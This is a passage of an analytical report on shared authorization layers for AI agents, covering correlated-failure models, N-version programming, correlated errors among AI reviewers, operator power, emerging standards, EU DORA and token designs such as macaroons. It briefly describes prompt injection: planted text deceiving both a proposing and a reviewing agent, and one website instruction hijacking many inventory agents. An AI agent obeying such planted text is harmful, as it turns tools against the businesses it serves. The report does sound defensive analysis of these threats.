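With many applications the second term almost vanishes, and the shared layer's failure rate must be close to the square of the separate rate. How demanding that is depends on how bad the separate checks are:

| Yearly failure rate of each separate check | Break-even rate for a layer shared by 100 applications | How many times more reliable the layer must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 |
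| 10% | 1.09% | 9 |
| 30% | 9.21% | 3 |

An ordinary shared layer can help a company whose teams write poor checks, but it would have to be exceptional to help one whose teams already write good checks. The percentages from the surveys of public MCP servers can't stand in for p, because the surveys counted flaws, and a flaw can go unexploited for years. The large number of flaws they found therefore doesn't establish that the bottom row is the realistic one.

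The model has so far assumed that separate checks fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year of an event that defeats all of them at once, such as a bug in a library they all use, and that in other years each check fails with probability 9%. The expected number of failures barely changes, from 10 to 9.9. The score changes a lot:

0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × (9² + 8.19) ≈ 100 + 88 = 188

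Here 8.19 is the variance in an ordinary year. The shared layer's score of 200 is now only slightly worse than the separate checks' score, and its break-even rate has risen to 1.88%. More than half of the separate checks' score comes from an event that happens once a century on average. Hardly anyone would notice the dependence in ordinary records, because the correlation between any two applications' failures is only about 0.09.

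### What changes the result

This result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of N. If harm grew in proportion to N, the shared layer would do much less harm, 2 compared with 10. If harm grows as a power of N, the shared layer becomes the worse choice at an exponent of about 1.7, and the real exponent may be lower than that. When each application leaks a different customer's records, 100 leaks on one day may do about as much harm as 100 leaks over ten years. Harm can even grow more slowly than N, for instance when every application leaks a copy of the same customer list. The square is more plausible for payments, hospital records and factory controls, because people depend on having some of them working at any given time.

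The model also assumes that every failure of the shared layer reaches all 100 applications. Many real faults reach fewer, because they affect only one version or one rarely used type of request. If a failure reached only 70 applications, the shared layer's score at 2% would be 0.02 × 70² = 98, which is lower than the score for separate checks.

The model is also biased in the opposite direction, in favor of the shared layer, because it leaves out the local mistakes that remain when applications supply the layer with facts about records, owners and amounts. A shared layer with a 1% failure rate scores 100 and seems to pass the test. If each application also has a 3% chance of sending wrong facts in a year when the layer works, the score rises to about 112 and the layer narrowly fails.

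This way of weighing mistakes ignores how long they last, so a wrong rule that a central team corrects in an hour counts the same as one that stays in place for a year. Fast central repair would favor shared infrastructure, as long as someone notices the mistake.

Finally, the calculation keeps the shared layer's chance of failure at 2% however many applications join, but a larger layer will probably attract more attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, uses the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of using a popular product. A common product is an attractive target, and malicious software that spreads from machine to machine is more likely to find another vulnerable one. Suppose a shared layer grows from 100 to 200 applications and its chance of failure doubles with its value to attackers, from 2% to 4%. Its score rises from 200 to 0.04 × 200² = 1,600, compared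 with 418 for separate checks across 200 applications. The operator of a larger layer can also afford more defenders, so the chance of failure need not rise, but the break-even rate gets no easier to meet as applications join.

### Separately written programs

The assumption of independence has a long history in software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Engineers hoped to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two particular versions should fail together once in a million cases.

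Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program examined simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on one million more test cases.

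Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities had faults in common, despite the different teaching. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working alone go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

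Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper drew a modest conclusion from an experiment on one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and did not find that separate versions are useless. Joint failures were much more common than if the versions had failed independently, but they still affected only about one case in 800.

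*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The programs came from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

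Separate versions still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three voting together failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. Of the possible groups, 68% never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. The study tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the versions, the share fell below 30%.

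If 100 application teams ask the same coding model to write their authorization checks, they may therefore get 100 seemingly separate programs that misread the same awkward case. None of these experiments tested authorization code, and different applications have different specifications, which should reduce the overlap. Still, the version of the probability model with a 1% common event fits this evidence better than the version without one.

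The frequency of such events would be hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. A company choosing an authorization layer faces a milder version of this problem. A layer that fails with probability 2% a year has an 82% chance of running for ten years without a failure, and one at the break-even rate of 1.09% has a 90% chance. Ten years without a failure is therefore very weak evidence of which one the company has bought.

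### A second AI reviewer

Many organizations require a second person to approve risky actions, a practice called multi-party authorization. It works because the second person has different knowledge and tends to make different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues warn that similar AI agents lack that advantage, and that one piece of planted text may deceive both the agent that proposes an action and the agent that reviews it. Their agenda recommends human review, limits enforced by hardware, or mathematical proof as more independent safeguards.

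They argue this point without measuring it, but others have measured how often models err together. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two agents triaged 82,332 cases. One was wrong in 19.3% of them and the other in 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When one agent erred, the other was right only about 31% of the time, compared with about 80% under independence. The combined system's dangerous misses, cases it rated too low, were even harder to catch. The agents agreed in 90.6% of these, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would not have gone off.

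Models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors are also correlated, but usually only at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

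Adding reviewers and taking a vote can reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

A company that wants to know how often every reviewer will fail at once can't calculate it from the correlations between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common types of request and three reviewers:

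| Type of request | Reviewers who are wrong, arrangement A | Reviewers who are wrong, arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | Only Ann | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | Only Ben | Ann and Cho |
| 4 | Only Cho | Ben and Cho |

In both arrangements, each reviewer is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. Yet all three are wrong together on a quarter of requests in arrangement A and never in arrangement B. Chen found a similar gap in practice, where 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The finding rests on only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

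Most of these tests used exam questions, forecasts or triage, and approving a tool call is a different job. A reviewer that receives the proposed payment but not the email behind it can't fall for text planted in that email. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for imperfect AI reviewers that check people's work. People get tired, overlook things in plain view and grow used to small violations, so a mediocre AI reviewer may catch what they miss if it makes different kinds of errors. That argument supports pairing an AI with a person more than it supports pairing two similar AIs. A fixed limit in a decision point, such as a cap on payments, has the advantage that no wording in an email can change it.

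### The software monoculture debate

Security researchers argued about shared software long before AI agents. They borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the word to Microsoft Windows, which by one count made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

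Geer and colleagues base their argument on the difference between redundancy and diversity. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but spares with the same vulnerability don't help when an attack can reach them all. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached were similar. Many computers were still unpatched when Slammer struck, although a fix for the flaw it used had been available for six months. They concluded that risk in government and critical infrastructure grows faster than the number of computers, which the square in the model represents. They proposed limiting each operating system to 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

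The report's publisher, a trade association, had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during antitrust proceedings, but the association and the report's writers both said they had reached their conclusions independently. The argument does not depend on the company being Microsoft, and the report says it would apply to any firm with similar dominance.

In the model, a 50% cap means two shared layers with 50 applications each. If each layer fails independently with probability 2%, the expected number of failures is still 2, but the score falls from 200 to 102, slightly better than the separate checks. This assumes the company runs two layers as well as it ran one. If divided attention doubles each layer's failure rate to 4%, the score rises to 208, slightly worse than with a single layer.

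Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, made much the same objection in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argues that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also doubts that two systems provide much diversity, compared with the hundreds of varieties in crops that resist disease. Nimda supports that doubt, because it could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. An attacker who prepares an exploit for each of two authorization layers can make them fail together, no matter how different they are.

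Ken Birman and Fred Schneider took up the question when the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. They held a workshop of experts in October 2007, wrote it up in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), and then published an article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009). The workshop report avoids a single verdict on uniformity by separating three kinds of attack:

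| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | A similar weakness in agent authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake by an administrator or user in setting up a system | Helps, because experts can prepare one careful set-up | A tool server that its developer left open to anyone |
| Technology | A bug or design error in the software | Harms, because every copy has the same bug | A decision point that misreads certain addresses |
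| Trust | One machine's misplaced trust in another | Helps, because diverse machines offer more ways in | An application that accepts any request from an internal agent |

The last row shows that diversity doesn't always contain damage. If machines trust one another, an intruder who breaks into the weakest can use it to reach the rest, and a varied group is more likely to include a weak machine. The model with 100 separate checks assumed that each failure stays in its own application. If failures can spread, one failed check is enough to open all 100 applications, and the chance that at least one check fails in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. Separate checks would then be far worse than the shared layer. Keeping them separate makes sense only if the applications don't trust each other's agents.

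Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead. They believed that configuration mistakes were the easiest and probably the most common route for attackers, though they had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers who could no longer exploit careless settings to turn to bugs in the common software. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to the risk after a company adopts a shared layer. The many open MCP servers suggest that configuration is still the main weakness in agent authorization, which favors sharing now. That case could weaken once most companies have closed those gaps.

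The workshop report suggests artificial diversity to protect uniform software from bugs. Each copy of a program arranges its memory at random, so an attack that depends on the exact arrangement fails on most copies. The defense doesn't always work, and when it does, it usually turns a break-in into a crash, which for an authorization layer means an outage. It also can't correct a wrong rule, because the rearrangement is designed to preserve what the program does. Every copy would still apply the $10,000 limit.

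The report treats successful standards as a monoculture too, since attackers have good reason to study a design that everyone uses.

### When everyone follows the same algorithm

Sharing can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want one employee from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

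If both use the vendor's ranking, whoever chooses second always gets the vendor's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the firm that chooses second often still gets its own first choice, because the other firm picked someone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan write the condition that makes this valuable as

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π and σ are two independent rankings of equal accuracy. π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates that π ranks first and second, and σ₁ is the true value of the candidate that σ ranks first. The condition means that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Under this condition and one other, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the vendor, whatever the other firm does, even though both would be better off if neither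 used it.

Later work makes this less worrying. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalize the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves, provided each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than wrongly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a common algorithm can match or beat separate ones if it pools all their information. Much of the loss in the hiring model comes from discarding information, which a vendor could avoid.

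The result only partly applies to authorization. Firms compete for candidates, but one application's permission to read a file doesn't use up another's. A closer parallel is a candidate whom every employer rejects because they all use the same ranking. If a shared layer wrongly marks an agent as malicious, all 100 applications will refuse it, and its user can't just switch to another application.

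The incentive is similar as well. In the model with 100 applications, each owner has a good reason to join the shared layer, because joining lowers the risk to their own application from 10% to 2%. When all of them join, the group's score rises from 109 to 200. No owner has made a mistake, because most of the extra harm comes from the other 99 applications failing on the same day, which individual owners don't include in their calculations.

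## Who writes the standards and who runs the services

The operator of a shared layer has power over its customers even if the layer never fails. Each owner who joins to reduce their own risk gives the operator more say over which agents may work and on what terms.

This concentration of control is separate from technical concentration. A cloud company could run 12 regional authorization services on different code, so that no single fault stops them all, and still ban a competitor's agents from all 12 with one decision. With a popular open-source decision point, one bug could affect thousands of firms, but the maintainers can't make any firm's copy refuse an agent as long as firms choose which updates to install.

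### What an operator could do

| Power | What applications must share | Evidence of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing agents | A running service or stored credentials | Deliberate refusals by individual websites; an accidental one at a shared gateway |
| Favoring its own agents | A running service | An incentive, with a precedent in web search |
| Seeing what users do | A running service | The access comes with the job; misuse is only a possibility so far |
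| Setting defaults | A standard, code or a running service | Strong |
| Making it costly to leave | Stored credentials, or rules in the operator's own format | The costs are real; deliberate obstruction is only an incentive |

An operator can refuse an agent just by returning "deny", as LiteLLM's gateway once did by mistake. Websites have refused agents deliberately. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users, to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Amazon said that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. Both motives are plausible. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent that compares prices and buys without showing its user an advertisement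 threatens some existing businesses. If a shared authorization layer refused an agent, the agent would lose access to every application behind that layer, not just one shop.

Favoritism would be harder to notice. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan writes that an operator could, for example, set higher usage limits for preferred agents, deliver their messages first, or secretly exempt them from defenses against bots.

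An operator can't avoid seeing what users do, because a decision point needs to know who is asking, what action they want to take, and on what object. The operator can promise not to use this information for anything else, but customers have few ways to check.

The best evidence concerns defaults. Ready-made OAuth software offered dynamic registration, and most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested used it unsafely. Microsoft charged extra for the log that exposed the 2023 intrusion, and that decision affected which victims could detect the theft.

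Leaving can take a lot of work even if the operator does nothing to prevent it. Suppose a company with 200 employees and 600 stored credentials changes provider. The new provider generally can't reuse the old one's tokens, so employees have to approve 600 connections again. At three minutes each, that takes 30 hours, which probably wouldn't stop the company from switching. Moving the rules takes longer. With the AuthZEN interface, the company can keep its enforcement points, but the interface doesn't standardize the language of the rules. If the company has 400 rules and each takes an hour to translate and test, that adds 400 hours, and a bad translation may permit something the old rule forbade.

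### Chan's case for monitoring first

Chan, who also led the earlier paper on infrastructure for agents, expects private companies to build most of it because it makes their products more useful. People are more willing to use an agent if they can cap its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes. Website operators want to admit agents that buy things and keep out agents that post spam. Agents that deal with each other need compatible protocols, which existing internet standards bodies can help supply.

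Only the gap in official identification clearly requires government action. A business may want its agent to show suppliers a government ID, but suppliers can't verify the ID unless the government provides a way to check it, such as a public key.

Companies have the weakest incentives to build protection against systemic risks. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hijacks all the agents by planting one instruction on a supplier's website. Companies could pool anonymized records of agents' behavior to find large failures early, and "circuit breakers" could pause agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges pause trading. But few customers will choose an agent because it makes the whole system safer, and competitors may not want to share information. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped arrange an information-sharing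 agreement among leading AI companies.

Chan is less sure that private infrastructure will be secure, neutral and interoperable. Chan is fairly optimistic about security, since private companies championed encrypting web traffic and many depend on a reputation for safety. However, customers may not demand security until a well-publicized failure. Chan sees incentives for bad behavior on neutrality and interoperability, but no clear evidence of it yet. An operator that also makes agents could favor its own, and a platform could stop customers from taking an agent's certification elsewhere, much as a business can't transfer its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

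Chan therefore recommends that governments monitor these problems before intervening heavily. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents and infrastructure, cybersecurity agencies could help organizations find vulnerabilities, and other agencies could track where businesses and critical infrastructure use agents. If the evidence shows that private infrastructure is failing, governments could bring companies together to write standards, regulate them, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan also cautions that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, that lobbying may weaken them, and that people may avoid them for fear of surveillance.

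### The case for acting sooner

Some of Chan's examples also support earlier intervention, because the safeguards came only after the kind of damage they were meant to prevent. The United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 financial crisis, and its securities regulator standardized circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash.

Payment cards followed the same pattern. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar says that US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, before the industry replaced magnetic stripes with chips. He wants governments, standards bodies and companies to agree on how agents prove their authority before agents' payments lead to similar losses. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which writes such standards, so the argument also serves its interests.

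*Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), a report for the UK government by Jason Furman and a panel of experts, argued that digital markets often tip toward one or two companies and that ordinary competition cases move too slowly to prevent lasting harm. It proposed a code of conduct, set in advance, for the most powerful platforms, and measures to help people move their data between services. The European Commission, for example, began investigating Google's shopping service in 2010 but did not rule until 2017 that Google had illegally favored the service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. If a case against an authorization provider took that long, customers might build hundreds of applications around the provider before the case ended.

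Early technical rules could do harm too. If a law passed in the spring of 2025 had required the latest version of MCP, it might have kept dynamic registration in use for years after the protocol moved on. Rules about an operator's conduct don't carry the same risk, because a duty to give reasons for refusing an agent, or to let customers export their rules and logs, would make sense with any protocol. The case for early intervention is therefore much stronger for conduct and portability than for technical design.

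Monitoring would also work better with some early rules. An agency can test for favoritism by sending identical requests from two agents and comparing the results. But it would need the operator's records to tell whether a difference was deliberate.

### Standards and products in late 2026

The US government has mostly chosen to convene companies and publish guidance. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a program to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. NIST promises voluntary guidelines in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The program also aims to cement US dominance in the technology, so it is industrial policy as well as safety policy.

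That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. They asked, for instance, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how a system could tell whether a user may see the result when an agent combines several sources. The first phase would cover agents inside organizations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help mainly where one company already controls both the agents and the tools.

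*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session, reported that NIST had received more than 600 formal responses and still described the project as planned. Two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that let organizations reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). SpruceID, an identity software company, emphasized limits on what a compromised agent can do. Some companies in this debate also sell what they recommend. Persona (2026), for example, sells identity verification and argues that verified human identity underlies the security of agents.

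NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on the comments, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords and that companies are repeating old mistakes as they rush to deploy agents. Booth (2026) followed in October with general design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops OAuth, and anyone can submit a draft. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the proposals the IETF's OAuth group discusses are at different stages and that discussion does not make them standards. One draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design for managing agents' identities from creation to removal. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that it was still an individual submission with unfinished security sections.

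Two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) covers agents that people reach by phone or text message, where the usual OAuth login in a browser doesn't work. The agent collects identifying details from the user to obtain a token. The draft expired in April 2026.

The other proposal, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), is still active. It gives each agent its own cryptographic identity, which any service can verify without registering the agent in advance. A "person server" can represent the user, collect consent and issue tokens. Hardt published version 10 in August, and it remains current until February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

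Hardt acknowledges that a person server would be a high-value target, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge identity claims to every service that accepts it. The draft's main safeguard against central control is that users choose their server and can move to another at any time. But services recognize a user by the server's address and an identifier it assigns. A service that relies on these alone would treat a user who has moved as a new customer. The safeguard is much weaker if users could lose their accounts by moving.

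Large companies write many of the other drafts. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a group from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, describes how to combine several OAuth extensions. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes employees of China Mobile and Huawei, argues that agents need more than OAuth currently offers. Writing a standard lets a company shape which requests are possible, though not refuse agents or read their requests. A company that can pay engineers to attend meetings for years has an advantage here over customers who can't.

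In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people expect finer control over agents than current identity systems provide. The FIDO Alliance, best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, is working on ways to link an agent's credentials to its user. In August, NIST described this work as in its early phases. Google and Mastercard have each contributed a framework for payments by agents, according to Shikiar, who argues that no single company should try to vouch for every agent. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes further work at GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and iProov, which sells biometric checks.

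Vendors are releasing much new technology before the standards arrive, according to *Agent identity standardisation efforts*, a post by an identity specialist who works closely with Microsoft's identity team. Microsoft's Entra Agent IDs, for example, let agents act only as delegates and never log in by themselves. In September, Nvidia introduced a platform that controls agents as they run and can add hardware monitoring, Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

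### Whether this variety protects customers

No single company controls agent authorization, because many bodies and vendors work on it. But this protects individual customers less than the number of products suggests, because many of the products do different jobs. Otsuka and colleagues found that some keep registers of agents, some issue credentials, and others help websites decide which agents to trust. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, likewise found less duplication between two major standards bodies than one might expect.

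A register of agents cannot replace a credential issuer that fails, so a company that needs both will have an outage if either one fails. If every tool call depends on five suppliers, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The company should then expect about 44 hours of interruptions a year, compared with about 9 hours with a single supplier.

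Customers benefit from a choice of similar products only if they can switch between them. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors' products use incompatible credentials, follow different delegation rules and trust different issuers. This may not be deliberate, but it is early evidence of the interoperability problem that Chan wanted governments to watch for. Each company may have to write its own code to translate between products, which would recreate the separate, homemade checks that a shared layer was supposed to replace. The identity specialist's post warns that many developers already find these protocols too complex to implement well, and some will use a shared key instead.

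Several competing operators that follow one standard would protect customers better, since a common standard makes it easier to replace an operator. Shikiar offers passkeys as a model. Apple, Google and Microsoft committed to passkeys in 2022, but the FIDO Alliance did not publish draft specifications for securely moving them between providers until October 2024. If agent standards also postpone portability, customers may find it hard to leave their provider even though the standard is open.

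### The privacy cost of identifying agents

Better identification helps investigators find out which agent did what, but can also expose the agent's user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal nearly all of this, but little of it could be learned from a list of the airline websites they visited. If several services recognize the same agent, they can combine what they know about its user.

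Hardt's draft reduces this risk by recommending a different user identifier for each service. If a person's agent uses 50 services, none of them can use the identifier to match its records with those of the other 49, though an email address or employer's name in the token could still let them do so. The person server's operator, which the user chooses, can see the authorization requests for all 50, so the design moves the privacy risk to that one operator.

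Keeping evidence for audits adds to the risk. Hardt recommends short-lived keys, partly for privacy, but investigators can't easily verify an old signature once its key is gone. An organization that needs lasting evidence has to archive signed requests and their keys, and anyone who gets into the archive can use it to trace people's activity.

A service often doesn't need to know who the user is. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove its authority for an action without identifying the person who granted it. An airline needs to know that an agent may spend $400 on a ticket, and by law it needs the passenger's name, but a site that only compares fares needs neither. Governments may push for more identification. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, as saying that federal agencies don't yet have a unified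 system for establishing agents' identities. Such a system would make sense for agents that handle government secrets but would be excessive for an assistant that reads the news.

### Supervising critical suppliers

The European Union already supervises technology companies whose failure could disrupt many banks at once. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts duties on financial firms and their most important suppliers.

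A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents to its supervisor. Before it relies on a supplier for a critical function, it must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it already depends on that company for other services. Contracts for critical functions must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier. A bank that used a hosted authorization service for its payment agents would therefore have to plan, before any dispute with the provider, how to move its rules and credentials.

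European financial authorities also designate suppliers as critical, based on how many important firms depend on them, what for, and how easily those firms could switch. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Google Cloud, the operator in the 2025 outage, and Microsoft, the operator in the 2023 key theft. A lead authority oversees each supplier and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months, or about 0.5% of its annual revenue at most.

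The authority can't fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't, and the authority can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service, but they may hesitate if hundreds of banks need it every day.

DORA's registers would give governments much of the information Chan wants them to collect, and its exit plans address lock-in directly. But the law's purpose is to keep financial services running. It does not stop an operator from favoring its own agents, and it covers hospitals and factories only if they use the same supplier as a bank. It also works through contracts with suppliers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source decision point has no contract with the banks that download it, so they would probably fall outside the law even if every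 bank in Europe ran the code.

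## Designs that limit how far a failure spreads

A tested exit plan helps a bank that has weeks to leave its supplier, but in the first hour of a failure, the harm depends more on how the supplier built the service. Several designs can contain an outage, a break-in or a wrong rule. None contains all three, and some make one kind of failure smaller by making another more likely.

### Common rules, local decisions

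A company can write its rules once and still make each decision inside the application that needs it. The central team publishes a signed file of rules. Each application runs its own copy of the decision point, which downloads the file about every 30 seconds, verifies the signature and switches to the new rules. When an agent calls a tool, the local copy decides whether to allow the call without contacting another server.

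If the server that distributes the file goes down, agents can keep working because the local copies still apply the rules they have, but nobody can change a rule or withdraw a permission until the server returns. Breaking into one application gives an intruder control of only one decision point, unless the intruder also steals the key that signs the file, which gives control of all of them. A wrong rule spreads as fast as a correct one, as Google's faulty policy did in June 2025.

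Local copies also don't share a running total. A company that caps payments to one supplier at $10,000 a day can still enforce this cap by giving each of four applications its own $2,500 limit. The applications then can't exceed $10,000 together, even if they lose contact with each other. But any one of them will reject a legitimate $3,000 invoice, even on a day when the other three have spent nothing.

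Companies can also divide rule-writing among teams. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses for agents that help run its data center networks. Each team that owns a tool keeps a file listing which roles may call which functions, and with which arguments. A mistake in one team's file therefore affects only that team's tool. A reviewer has to approve every change, and one engine applies all the files. Some platform-wide rules override the teams' files, and a mistake in those would still affect every tool.

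The teams took over the files in the fourth month. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Over eight months, the system had no unauthorized writes and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at the 450 daily agent operations in the paper's table of results. (The abstract gives thousands of operations a day, for agents and scripted workflows together.)

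The absence of unauthorized writes is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The system doesn't let agents change the core platform or network devices. An agent that finds a fault there hands the repair to a workflow that people wrote and tested beforehand. A harmful write that a faulty rule permitted would also count as authorized, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume tool teams know enough about security to write correct rules. Their design decentralizes rule-writing, but all the tools still depend on one engine, and the published results don't cover that engine's outages.

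### Tokens that need no central server

A local decision point still has to establish what authority a caller holds. It can query the issuer about each token or verify the token locally.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The email service starts with a secret key K and computes

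s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

It gives the office assistant the identifier and s₀. Before delegating, the assistant adds a restriction c₁, such as "only to Alice", and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The assistant passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. A sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way. To remove c₁, it would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. The email service knows K, so it can repeat the steps, compare the final codes and check that every restriction holds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits macaroons with pioneering this kind of narrowing and extends it to whole chains of delegation, so that a rule can depend on who delegated to whom.

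Anyone who can verify a macaroon in this way can also forge one, because both require the secret key K. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, and its tokens can contain small logical rules that the receiving service evaluates locally, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains. If 40 services share one macaroon key, an intruder who breaks into any of them can forge tokens for all 40. With Biscuit, the services hold only a public key, which can't be used to forge tokens, so the intruder would have to break into the issuer.

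For companies that manage their agents centrally, South points to OAuth Token Exchange, in which an agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token each time it delegates. This simplifies revocation but adds a delay, and delegation stops when the server is down. Tokens that agents can narrow offline suit looser networks of agents, although it is still unsettled how they fit with existing web standards.

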